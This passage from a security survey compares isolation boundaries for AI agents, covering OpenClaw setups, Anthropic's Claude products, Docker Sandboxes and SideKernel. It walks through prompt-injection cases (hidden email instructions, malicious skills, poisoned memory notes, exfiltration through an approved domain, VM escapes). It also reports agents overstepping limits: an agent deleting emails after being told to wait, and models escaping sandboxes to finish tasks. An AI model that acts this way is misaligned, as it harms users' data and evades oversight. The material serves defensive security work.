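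Owners who turn on sandboxing have to choose which sessions it covers. One setting covers every session except the owner's main one. That helps protect against strangers in a group chat, but if the owner asks for an email summary in the main session, any instructions hidden in the email reach an agent that can run commands on the host. The setting that covers all sessions is safer, but its network block applies only to the container, so an agent allowed to send messages can still pass data out through the gateway.

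Turning on the sandbox is worthwhile, but the larger weakness in the case for a whole-computer boundary is that it depends on everything on the computer belonging to the agent's trust group, which is almost never true on an everyday laptop.

### Four places to run a personal agent

Someone who uses OpenClaw to sort email and arrange travel might have bank and work passwords stored in their browser. They might also keep the family's tax records on a home network drive that any device in the house can open. If the agent reads an email with hidden instructions and installs a malicious skill, an attacker can run commands with the agent's authority. Malicious skills are common enough for this to be realistic. IMDA cites a security company's count of 824 on ClawHub by mid-February 2026.

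The table shows what the attacker could reach, assuming that the owner has left the sandbox off.

| Where OpenClaw runs | Email account | Saved passwords | Tax records on the home network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday laptop, owner's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday laptop, separate account | Yes | Only through a further flaw or a careless file permission | Yes |
| Spare computer at home | Yes | Only if the owner copies or syncs them there | Yes, unless the computer is on a separate network |
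| Rented server | Yes | Only if the owner copies or syncs them there | Only through a private network link or a paired device |

When OpenClaw runs on the owner's everyday laptop under the owner's own account, the attacker does not need to escape from anything. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on any standard personal or work computer, and IMDA gives similar advice for devices that hold sensitive data. Steinberger has replied to critics that most of the recent hardening deals with threats from multiple users, which most owners never face. He may be right, but the attack in this example needs only one user and one email.

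Running the agent in a separate account on the same laptop costs nothing and protects the saved passwords, as long as that account has no administrator rights. The kernel stops programs in one account from opening another account's private files. But both accounts share that kernel, so on a Linux laptop without the fix, the Copy Fail flaw would have let the attacker become administrator and read everything. The separate account also doesn't protect the tax records, because both accounts use the same network connection. Microsoft has since announced more ways to confine agents on an everyday computer. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes one that limits a process's access to files and the network.

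An agent on a spare computer doesn't share a kernel with the owner's main machine, but the owner can easily undo this benefit during setup by signing in to a personal Apple or Google account, which may copy saved passwords to the new machine. OpenClaw's developers warn against using personal accounts and password managers on a machine that runs a company's shared agent, and the same precaution makes sense at home. The spare computer also needs its own network. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked*, a guide from a security vendor, suggests an isolated Mac mini on a guest network. Many home routers offer guest networks, which give visitors internet access but keep them away from the household's other devices. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates the isolation of a Mac mini or Raspberry Pi as only medium, which seems fair for a machine on the ordinary home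 network.

Microsoft and DefectDojo accept a dedicated virtual machine as an alternative to the spare computer. The user then doesn't have to buy hardware, but the laptop's kernel and hypervisor have to withstand attack, and the virtual machine often has the same access to the home network as the laptop. IMDA warns that a container or virtual machine may not be enough without further safeguards, including limits on outgoing traffic.

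A rented server keeps the attacker away from the home. It is usually a virtual machine, so the owner depends on the cloud provider's hypervisor. But the server has a public internet address, so a wrong setting can expose the gateway to everyone. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that researchers at Bitsight, a security company, saw 679 publicly exposed OpenClaw installations on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February. OpenClaw's developers recommend reaching a remote gateway through a private network or an encrypted tunnel. They also warn that their container images, unlike an ordinary installation, accept outside connections by default and need authentication.

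An owner who wants the assistant to fetch files from the laptop might pair the laptop with the rented gateway, but pairing can undo the separation between the server and the home. Commands on a paired computer also run without approval by default, so the hijacked agent could then reach the saved passwords and the tax records. The owner can forbid commands on the laptop or leave it unpaired.

For most people in this position, a rented server or a spare computer on its own network is a reasonable boundary. The server is better if the home network is full of unprotected devices, and the spare computer is better if the owner doesn't feel able to secure a machine on the public internet. A separate account on the laptop is a much weaker third choice, though still far better than running the agent in the owner's account.

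### The mailbox and the agent's memory

None of the four arrangements protects the email account, because the owner has given the agent access to it. In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted hundreds of emails from her inbox after she told it to wait for confirmation. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. No attacker was involved, and running the agent on a separate computer did not protect the mailbox. An attacker could do worse by taking over the owner's other accounts, since many websites send password-reset links by email.

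Yue's experience also shows why an instruction to ask first is a poor safeguard. IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system, so that it doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises people to be suspicious of any action the agent proposes right after reading a web page or message. This is sensible but helps only if the agent has to propose the action before taking it, and OpenClaw's default settings let it run commands without approval.

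Limiting the agent's access is more dependable. Microsoft recommends creating accounts solely for the agent, with access only to non-sensitive data, and Sophos would also keep sensitive data away from it. This makes a personal assistant much less useful. IMDA acknowledges the trade-off and asks that owners accept the risk deliberately rather than through default settings they overlooked. In the example, the owner could give the agent its own email address and forward only travel confirmations. The agent could still arrange trips, though it could not sort the inbox. A hijacker would learn the family's holiday plans but could not reset the bank password.

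OpenClaw's own security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that there is no perfectly secure way to set it up. O'Reilly would not give an agent unrestricted access to a business.

A dedicated machine also needs regular rebuilding. A personal assistant may run for months, and an attacker who changes its saved notes or scheduled tasks can keep control after the original email is gone. Microsoft advises owners to treat the machine as disposable, reinstall it regularly and rebuild it as soon as anything looks wrong. It suggests backing up the agent's working files without its credentials, so that a rebuild is quick. The backup needs checking, because one made after the attack may contain the attacker's instructions, which can be hard to spot. In an example from IMDA, one saved note is an instruction to gather financial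 data in one place for efficiency, and another is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable on its own, but an agent that follows both sends the data to the attacker. Rebuilding the computer also does not cancel an email token that the attacker has already copied, so the owner has to revoke the agent's credentials separately.

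## Anthropic's three products: a hosted container, a local process sandbox and a local virtual machine

OpenClaw's developers leave the choice of boundary to each owner. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes most of that choice for its customers, and chose differently for each of its three main agent products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains why. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also write and run code. Claude Code is the coding agent whose security guide earlier sections drew on. Claude Cowork does office work, mostly for people who do not program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, more than 90% of its use is not software development, and typical tasks include reconciling a quarter's spending and turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewals.

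Anthropic also trains its models to resist hostile instructions, but does not rely on that training alone. In one test of prompt injection, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. An attacker could get that many attempts by sending the agent's owner 100 emails. Claude models have also caused trouble without an attacker, and some have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

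The table shows the boundaries as they stood in May 2026 and what each one was meant to leave within a hijacked agent's reach.

| Product | Where the code ran | Boundary | Intended reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files of one session |
| Claude Code | User's computer | Operating-system restrictions on shell commands | Most files for reading, the project folder for changes, approved network addresses |
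| Claude Cowork | User's computer | Virtual machine | Folders the user connected, approved network addresses |

### A gVisor container for claude.ai

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, the code runs in a gVisor container on isolated servers, and its files last only for that session. Because none of the code runs on the user's computer, the boundary protects Anthropic's systems, and it protects customers from each other. gVisor's slowness with files matters little here, because a chart or a short calculation seldom needs many files.

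The arrangement is safe partly because Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's own files. Before the launch, Anthropic spent most of its review on the network settings, the logins between internal services and the software that manages the containers. Its engineers reasoned that these parts were new and untested, whereas skilled attackers had been testing gVisor for years.

Anthropic does not use gVisor for everything it hosts. Its *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a Claude Code cloud session as a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with the user's GitHub token held outside it. A likely reason is that coding sessions install packages and start databases, which gVisor handles slowly or may not support.

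### Claude Code and approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable because most users were developers, who could read a command and already installed strangers' packages several times a week. Within weeks, users were tiring of the prompts. They approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data, and the company reports that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

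Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and deserves approval, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A more useful measure would be how often people approve harmful commands. Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through* (2026), a company blog post, gives a second-hand report of a study of 40,000 runs in which people let through a third of malicious commands. If that figure is roughly right, human approval stops many attacks but fails too often to serve as the security boundary.

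Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They have stopped checking each action and intervene when the work goes wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but it depends on noticing the problem in time, which is harder when commands are longer or the user runs several agents at once.

Anthropic responded by restricting what commands could do and then no longer asking users to approve most of them. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, a restriction system built into macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux program that builds on namespaces. A command inside it can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access unless someone approves the address. This cut permission prompts by 84%, which is a measure of convenience. Any gain in security comes from the restrictions and perhaps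 from people reading the remaining prompts more carefully.

A newer feature called auto mode replaces many prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is safe. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its instructions. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

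As of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Code's sandbox as off by default and available on Windows only through a Linux environment. The sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, but users and administrators can turn off these retries.

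Suppose the developer with the web application has turned the sandbox on and Claude installs a malicious package. The package can still read the developer's cloud keys, because sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk by default. It will have trouble sending them anywhere, because its traffic must go through a proxy that checks each domain against a list. Anthropic stresses that such a sandbox needs both file and network limits, since an attacker can use a gap in one to get around the other. The developer can also hide the keys from sandboxed commands, but must specify which ones, as there is no default list.

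The test database causes more difficulty because Docker does not work inside the sandbox and most database programs cannot connect through its proxy. The developer can exempt the affected commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the developer's full access. Anthropic warns that this is risky when such a command acts on a file that Claude can edit. A project with several incompatible tools could need several exemptions, which would weaken the boundary further.

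Anthropic therefore recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime for unattended work. The sandbox runtime is a package that applies the same operating-system restrictions to an entire program. The ordinary sandbox suits a developer who is present and wants fewer interruptions.

### Matching the boundary to the user

These products led Anthropic to a general rule that isolation should be stronger for users who are less able to judge what the agent is about to do. A developer can usually tell a command that clears temporary files from one that deletes a project. An accountant shown the same command can only guess, so an approval prompt offers very little protection. Anthropic concludes that such users need a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions for them to approve.

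The rule is sound for prompts, but expertise protects people less than the rule suggests. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like ordinary work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. When the researchers repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server 24 times. Training the model to resist injected instructions did not help, because these instructions came from its legitimate user. Anthropic thinks only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

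The rule also doesn't account for what the agent could damage. A developer's laptop may hold cloud keys that can shut down a company's service, while many office workers have nothing comparable on theirs. Yet the developer gets the weaker boundary under Anthropic's rule. It would make more sense to set the strength of the boundary by the value of what the agent can reach, and to use the user's skill to decide who may grant exceptions.

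Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways a hostile project could affect Claude Code before the developer had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the developer trusts the project.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. It used Apple's hypervisor on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows, and the guest had its own Linux kernel, files and processes. *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, January 2026) identified the guest's Linux version as Ubuntu 22.04. Cowork also added restrictions inside the guest, including a system-call filter and a separate unprivileged user for each session. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms, two of which operate outside the guest's kernel. Those two should still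 work if an attacker takes over the guest, but the other four could fail.

The user chooses a folder on the host, and Cowork mounts it so that it also appears inside the guest. Any change the agent makes there changes the user's real files. Cowork offers three levels of access: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third level would guard against accidents like the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox, but the agent could still ruin a document by overwriting it. A company's administrators can limit which folders staff may connect.

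Trail of Bits says that a virtual machine is useful only if it shares something with the host, such as files, a screen or a network connection. Anything it shares may let an agent escape. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that an agent in Cowork's virtual machine could read and write files throughout the user's Mac, far beyond the connected folder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the security company Accomplish AI published this finding on 23 July and estimated that about 500,000 people were running local sessions on Macs.

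Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, though the latest version of Cowork already ran new work in the cloud by default. The company had designed the virtual machine so that a compromised Claude could reach only the workspace, but the design failed on these computers. Neither article attributes the failure to Apple's hypervisor. Anyone assessing a similar product should therefore check exactly what the host shares with the guest, not just which hypervisor it uses.

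Cowork handles credentials more cautiously than a typical OpenClaw installation. The user's passwords and logins stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets, and never enter the guest. The guest receives a limited token for one session, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login. This separation depends on the file boundary holding, as the July finding showed.

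### Moving the main loop onto the host

An agent's main loop is the software that calls the model and runs the tools it chooses. In OpenClaw, the gateway does this. In Cowork's first design, the loop ran inside the guest virtual machine. Anthropic saw this as a clear advantage because no program outside the boundary could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox.

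With this design, however, Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start, and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution in the guest. It also moved the local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent further abilities, such as querying a database. Inside the guest, these servers were hard to audit and tended to break when the guest changed. Some had to run on the host anyway to reach other programs there. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still described organisations from the trial period as awaiting the move.

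Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections available to code that the agent runs. The claim is fair for that code, since a malicious package that Claude installs is still inside the guest. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* adds that Cowork refuses to run commands when the virtual machine is unavailable, whereas Claude Code by default runs them without its sandbox if the sandbox is unavailable. Moving the loop also has a security benefit, since an attacker who takes over the guest can no longer alter the loop or its permission checks.

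But the agent also reads and writes files directly, fetches web pages and uses tool servers, and these actions now happen on the host. The Claude application checks which folders and addresses the agent is allowed to use. A mistake in those checks could now expose anything in the user's account, whereas before, when these actions took place in the guest, it could expose only what the guest could reach. Such checks are easy to get wrong. For example, Anthropic notes that a link in an approved folder may lead to a file elsewhere, so the software has to find out where a path ends before approving it.

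Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that web searches and web fetches bypass Cowork's network controls entirely, but Anthropic states that the application applies an organisation's network settings to fetches. The two accounts may describe different versions of Cowork. In both accounts, the virtual machine does not control these requests, so an administrator who wants to limit them has to test the application's own rules.

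The tool servers are the larger concern. They run with the user's full access, so if one of them can query the payroll database, a hijacked agent can use it to query the database too, and the virtual machine does not prevent this. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software that people choose to install, and lets administrators disable them. That is reasonable in a company with a competent IT department. For an individual, it brings back the problem that the virtual machine was meant to solve, because someone who cannot tell whether a command is safe probably cannot tell whether a tool server is safe either.

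Moving the loop therefore weakened security only a little for the code that Claude runs, but rather more for everything else Claude does. The loss is much smaller for a company that allows no local tool servers than for one that allows many.

### Data that left through an approved domain

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that an attacker could make Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. PromptArmor attributed this to a known weakness that Anthropic had not fixed. The attack worked without breaking out of the virtual machine because the network rules allowed uploads to Anthropic's API, which Cowork must contact to work.

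Anthropic now thinks of each entry in its list of approved domains as permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as the places Claude could connect to. The same applies to any such list. An operator who approves a file-sharing site so an agent can download a dataset has usually also approved uploads, possibly to a stranger's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, which runs inside the guest and passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy is in the guest because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software. The fix addresses the reported attack, but hostile code that took over the guest might be able to tamper with the proxy.

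### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack, such as an unfamiliar program reading many files. This software cannot inspect the inside of a virtual machine, so everything Cowork runs in its guest appears as a single hypervisor process. Anthropic reports that the security teams of large customers asked why.

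The isolation causes the blind spot, because a boundary that keeps the guest away from the host also keeps the host's security tools out of the guest. Anthropic lets administrators export records of Cowork's activity, but concedes that reading them afterwards is no replacement for live monitoring. Such records help a company reconstruct what an agent did, but are less likely to stop a malicious program while it is running. In June 2026, Cowork's activity was missing from both Anthropic's audit logs and its interface for compliance records. Anthropic has since added it to the compliance interface.

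Moving components onto the host makes them visible to the company's security software but less confined. The software can monitor a tool server on the host, which has the user's full access, but not a package in the guest, which has very little access. Most companies can tolerate this gap in monitoring because the least visible programs are also the most confined. It becomes a serious problem if an attacker escapes from the guest, since the early stages of the attack would have gone unmonitored.

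### Cowork's move to the cloud

Cowork has changed more since May than the other two products. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new Cowork tasks on personal plans have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026, and users can no longer choose to keep them on their own computers. Tasks already started on a user's computer can continue, and existing desktop installations in companies may still use the local virtual machine.

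In the cloud, each session gets a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Anthropic does not name the technology behind it. The main loop is again inside the boundary, along with the code that Claude runs. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox that nothing inside can reconfigure, which is an improvement on the local design. The tokens for connected services, such as email, also stay outside.

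Cloud sessions can still use files on the user's computer if the desktop application is open. The application supplies files only from folders the user has connected, and it checks each request before carrying it out. A hijacked session can therefore damage those folders much as before. To reach anything else on the laptop, it would have to defeat the application's checks rather than escape from a virtual machine, since the laptop no longer runs one.

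An escape from the sandbox would now threaten Anthropic's servers instead of one person's Mac. Anthropic can monitor and patch its servers far better than most people maintain a laptop, but those servers are shared by many customers, so a failure could affect many people at once. Anthropic also keeps copies of users' files on its servers until users delete the session. The model already ran on outside servers and received whatever Claude read, so the loss of privacy is smaller than it may seem.

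Anthropic recommends Claude Code to people who want new tasks to stay on their own computer. This does not fit well with the company's own rule. An office worker who chose Cowork because it required no technical judgement would move to a product whose sandbox is off by default and whose prompts are written for users who can read commands. That worker would be better off with the cloud version, or with Claude Code inside a virtual machine that someone else has set up.

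Cowork and claude.ai are also becoming less distinct. In September, Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available from any conversation on its personal plans. The minimal container, which could run code but never access a user's files, suited a chat service, but fewer people will use Claude in such a limited way.

### Standard and custom components

Anthropic concludes from its failures that the standard components (gVisor, the hypervisors and the system-call filters) were dependable. The flaws were in its own software, specifically in the handling of untrusted projects and in the proxy that enforced the list of approved domains. The measurement study of sandbox products gives this some support, since it found no published escape from gVisor in two years.

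Later reports describe more failures in custom-built components. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* describes a flaw in Cowork for the Mac that let a program already running under the user's account install persistent code in the virtual machine. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that researchers at Armadin gained full control of the virtual machine on Windows and removed its network limits. Anthropic does not consider the Windows finding a security issue, because the attacker must first be able to run code on the host. This argument has some merit, since both attacks begin outside the boundary and so provide little evidence about whether a hijacked agent could get out.

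The approved-domain failure supports the lesson less strongly than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's proxy worked as configured, and a widely used proxy with the same list would have let the same files through. The mistake was to treat a domain as harmless when anyone could open an account there. Anthropic then had to write more custom software to fix the problem.

The security record of the standard components also depends on who was attacking them. Most attackers look for the easiest way in, and few have any reason to spend months on a hypervisor while the custom parts have simple flaws. Anthropic published its account in May 2026, three months before GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine in a test. The test used QEMU and KVM, according to CyberInsider, so it did not involve the hypervisors beneath Cowork. But QEMU and KVM are also standard components that attackers have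 long targeted, and the model still found previously unknown flaws in them.

For an agent without such skills, Anthropic's advice is still good. It makes sense to use an established hypervisor or gVisor and to spend most of the review on the shared folders, the proxy and the permission checks. An operator cannot avoid custom parts, because no standard product comes configured with the folders and addresses a particular agent needs.

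## Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel: a small virtual machine for each agent on a laptop

Coding agents often have to run containers. The agent in the running example needs a test database, which many projects supply as a Docker image, and it may also have to check that the web application builds as an image. Claude Code's local sandbox does not support Docker, so the developer has to exempt Docker commands from it. Putting the whole agent in a container doesn't help much, because the agent then needs a way to start other containers from inside it.

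Docker Sandboxes, from the maker of the Docker container software, avoids this by running each agent in its own microVM on the user's laptop. Prasakis built SideKernel, a prototype for Macs, on the same principle, and surveyed developers to find out why so many use no sandbox.

### The Docker socket problem

The docker command is a client that sends requests to the Docker Engine, a background program that builds images and starts containers. The requests go through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. If someone mounts the host's Docker socket in the agent's container, the agent can use Docker just as the developer would.

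The agent can then also get around its own container. The engine normally has administrator rights, and it will start a container with extra folders or privileges if a client requests them. The agent can therefore request a second container without the first one's restrictions. An early version of Docker Sandboxes, which ran agents in ordinary containers, offered the socket as an option. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that this gave the agent full access to the engine, and advised users to choose it only if they fully trusted the code involved, a condition few coding tasks meet.

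A flaw in Docker Desktop, Docker's software for laptops, let a malicious container use the engine even without the socket, and possibly reach the user's files. Docker fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Another workaround, Docker-in-Docker, runs a second engine inside the agent's container. This keeps the agent away from the host's engine, but the container needs elevated privileges. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that those privileges undermine the isolation. Daytona's containers, which did badly in the measurement study, run in the same privileged mode.

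Docker has since replaced the container version of its product with microVMs. Each microVM has its own Linux kernel and Docker Engine, and the agent uses that engine to build images or start databases. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can act as administrator inside the microVM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to confine it. The agent's containers run inside the microVM, so hostile code that breaks out of one is still inside the microVM and gains little.

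Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor for this product because Firecracker runs only on Linux, and most of Docker's customers have laptops that run other operating systems. The monitor uses Apple's hypervisor on a Mac, Microsoft's on Windows and KVM on Linux. The measurement study's results for Firecracker are therefore weak evidence about Docker Sandboxes, and because the product is closed-source, outsiders cannot check its code as they can Firecracker's.

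### What still crosses the boundary

By default, Docker Sandboxes lets the agent read and change files in the developer's current folder, and its edits appear on the host immediately. Some project files contain commands that run when the developer commits a change, builds the application or opens the project in an editor. A hijacked agent may therefore not need to escape the virtual machine, because the developer may later run its code on the host. Docker advises users to review the agent's changes as they would an untrusted stranger's. Git's usual list of changes omits the scripts that Git runs automatically, so reviewing only that list would miss changes to them.

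Clone mode is safer because the agent edits a private copy of the project in the guest, and its work reaches the host only when the developer fetches it. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including the untracked files where developers often keep passwords. Users can also create a sandbox without a project folder from the host and copy in only what the agent needs.

Most outgoing connections pass through a proxy on the host, which permits only approved destinations. Users choose a starting policy. Docker says its Locked Down policy blocks even the model provider until the user approves it, while Balanced permits common development services. Docker's *Security model* warns that some entries in the default list are broad, such as all addresses under googleapis.com, which cover many services besides AI models. PromptArmor took files out of Claude Cowork through a single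 approved domain, so a list this broad gives attackers many possible ways to steal data.

The proxy also adds the developer's model-provider key to outgoing requests, so the key never has to enter the guest. SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and code repositories, also stay on the host, but by default any program in the guest can use them to authenticate. A hijacked agent could not copy these keys, but it could log in with them wherever the network policy allowed.

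Tool servers can bring back the socket problem. Local ones run on the host, as Claude Cowork's do, and any that start a container use the host's Docker Engine. Docker advises treating them as trusted parts of the host, so a user should register only those whose abilities would be safe for a hijacker to use.

In July 2026, Docker added a shared store of skills like those OpenClaw uses. According to Docker's release notes, new sandboxes could at first read and change the store by default. Docker's *Share agent skills* now lists read-only access as the default, but warns that a read-only sandbox still loads changes made by other sandboxes. If any sandbox can write to the store, all the sandboxes that use it belong to one trust group.

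The developer might give one agent an employer's source code and another a hobby project full of unfamiliar packages. If the hobby agent can write to the store, an attacker who hijacks it could alter a skill that the work agent later follows. A breach of one microVM could therefore lead to a breach of the other, even though they have separate kernels and no direct network connection. Turning the store off for the work agent prevents this. Updating Docker Sandboxes does not change existing sandboxes' access, so anyone who created sandboxes in the summer should check what access they have.

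stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a page that tracks published flaws, lists 12 in the product for 2026. The most severe could let hostile code in a sandbox on a Mac read or change files elsewhere on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes another that let a sandbox write to a folder the user had attached as read-only. Nearly all of the 12 concern the files, connections or credentials that Docker's software passes between guest and host, and none is an error in Apple's, Microsoft's or Linux's hypervisor. Claude Cowork's failures followed much the same pattern. A user can reduce the exposure by sharing less and installing updates promptly.

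### SideKernel and the reasons people skip sandboxes

SideKernel is designed to protect the host's programs and unshared files from a fully hostile agent, and to stop the agent from sending data out or attacking other machines. Its microVM runs a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers on Apple's virtualisation software. As in Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host supplies the agent's login.

Within this threat model, Prasakis accepts some risks for convenience. SideKernel shares the current folder automatically, because Claude Code can use that folder anyway when it runs on the host. If a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel makes the port available on the host. This lets the developer open a test website in a browser straight away, but a hostile agent could offer a malicious service the same way.

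Network control is cruder. A switch blocks everything except Anthropic's API, and users can't approve other sites individually, so an agent that needs to download packages has to run with the switch off. Users can also save installed packages and reuse them in later sandboxes, which saves time but would also carry over any malicious package.

These choices reflect an informal survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 (38%) were using a sandbox, while 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. The share is probably lower among developers in general, as Prasakis expects. But seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said their coding agent's built-in one was enough, so some people may have understood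 the question differently.

Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 complained of having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, 8 complained that it was difficult to get network connections to work, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only 4 complained that the sandbox was slow. More people in this small sample objected to the set-up than to the speed, although Docker argues that developers skip a sandbox if it starts slowly. Of the 7 who had given up using a sandbox, 6 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort.

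The 35 who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. A more convenient product might win back people who gave up, but it will not reach those who have never considered a sandbox. Developers of coding agents would probably help that group more by turning one on by default.

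### The comparison of five products

Prasakis then compared SideKernel with other microVM sandboxes that run on a Mac and let the user work with a coding agent directly. Of the 22 sandboxes considered, six qualified, one of which Prasakis could not get to work. The comparison uses 23 tests that cover the three main barriers from the survey. A product passes a test if it has a documented, built-in way to do the task, even an awkward one.

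| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built one of the products, designed the tests and ran them, and acknowledges the risk of bias. Fixed pass criteria make the scoring fairer, but they can't correct for the choice of tests. For example, only SideKernel passed the two clipboard tests, which were pasting images into the sandbox and copying text out of it. Docker's release notes from November describe both abilities, so Docker Sandboxes would probably score higher now.

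The tie at 19 also hides a difference in security, because every test counts equally. Pasting an image into Claude is worth as much as limiting the agent to approved websites, which SideKernel was the only one of the five unable to do. No test checked whether hostile code could escape the microVM, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Docker Sandboxes is the more sensible choice today, mainly because of its network rules. SideKernel is more useful as evidence that working in a microVM can feel almost like working directly on the Mac.

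### NVIDIA's order of priorities

Docker sells the separate kernel as the main protection. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, ranks it lower. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes three controls mandatory:

- The agent's network traffic may go only to known, approved places.
- The agent may not write files outside the project folder.
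- The agent may not change the settings or extensions of any agent, even those inside the project folder.

NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, a separate kernel, limits on what the agent can read, and measures to keep secrets away from it. NVIDIA prefers a virtual machine to gVisor, and gVisor to a fully shared kernel.

This order reflects the attacks that the team has seen. Someone who hijacks an agent can often steal data or gain a lasting foothold through ordinary network connections and file changes, without a kernel bug. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of later tests, lists missing network limits and readable secrets among the four most common weaknesses. Tight network limits slowed the testers by forcing them to work through the agent itself, but they could still often persuade the agent to reveal secrets in its chat replies. The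 later guidance accepts either a container or a virtual machine as the sandbox, if the operator has hardened it against escape.

Neither sort of protection replaces the other. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) compares OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, with Red Hat's containers that run inside virtual machines. OpenShell can catch data theft but cannot stop a kernel exploit, while Red Hat's product isolates kernel exploits but does not filter network traffic. Red Hat has an interest in selling the combination, but the two products do protect against different threats.

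NVIDIA's order is right for a single user who keeps the laptop's operating system up to date and whose agent works on a familiar project, does not need Docker and has no special hacking skill. The likely attacker then wants the developer's keys and uses a planted instruction or a malicious package to get them. Tight network rules stop most such thefts.

The order is harder to justify on a laptop that lacks recent fixes. heise's *Error in Docker Model Runner allows sandbox escape on macOS* mentions that attackers have already exploited the Copy Fail flaw. Rules on files and network traffic offer little protection if hostile code can take over the kernel that enforces them.

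A separate kernel should also be mandatory when the agent needs Docker, because the usual alternatives are access to the host's Docker socket, a privileged container or an exemption from the sandbox. The same applies to an agent that works unattended on unfamiliar code, since nobody is there to notice if something goes wrong.

Even a user who accepts NVIDIA's order may find a microVM the easiest way to follow much of it. The guest has access only to the folders the user shares, so the agent cannot normally read or write anywhere else on the host. On a laptop with cloud keys, the limit on reading matters more than NVIDIA's ranking suggests, because anything the agent can read can leak through an approved domain.

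However, Docker's default setup does not satisfy the third mandatory control. The agent can edit the agent settings in the shared project folder, and its changes may take effect when the developer next runs an agent on the host. Clone mode prevents this if the developer checks the settings before accepting the agent's work.

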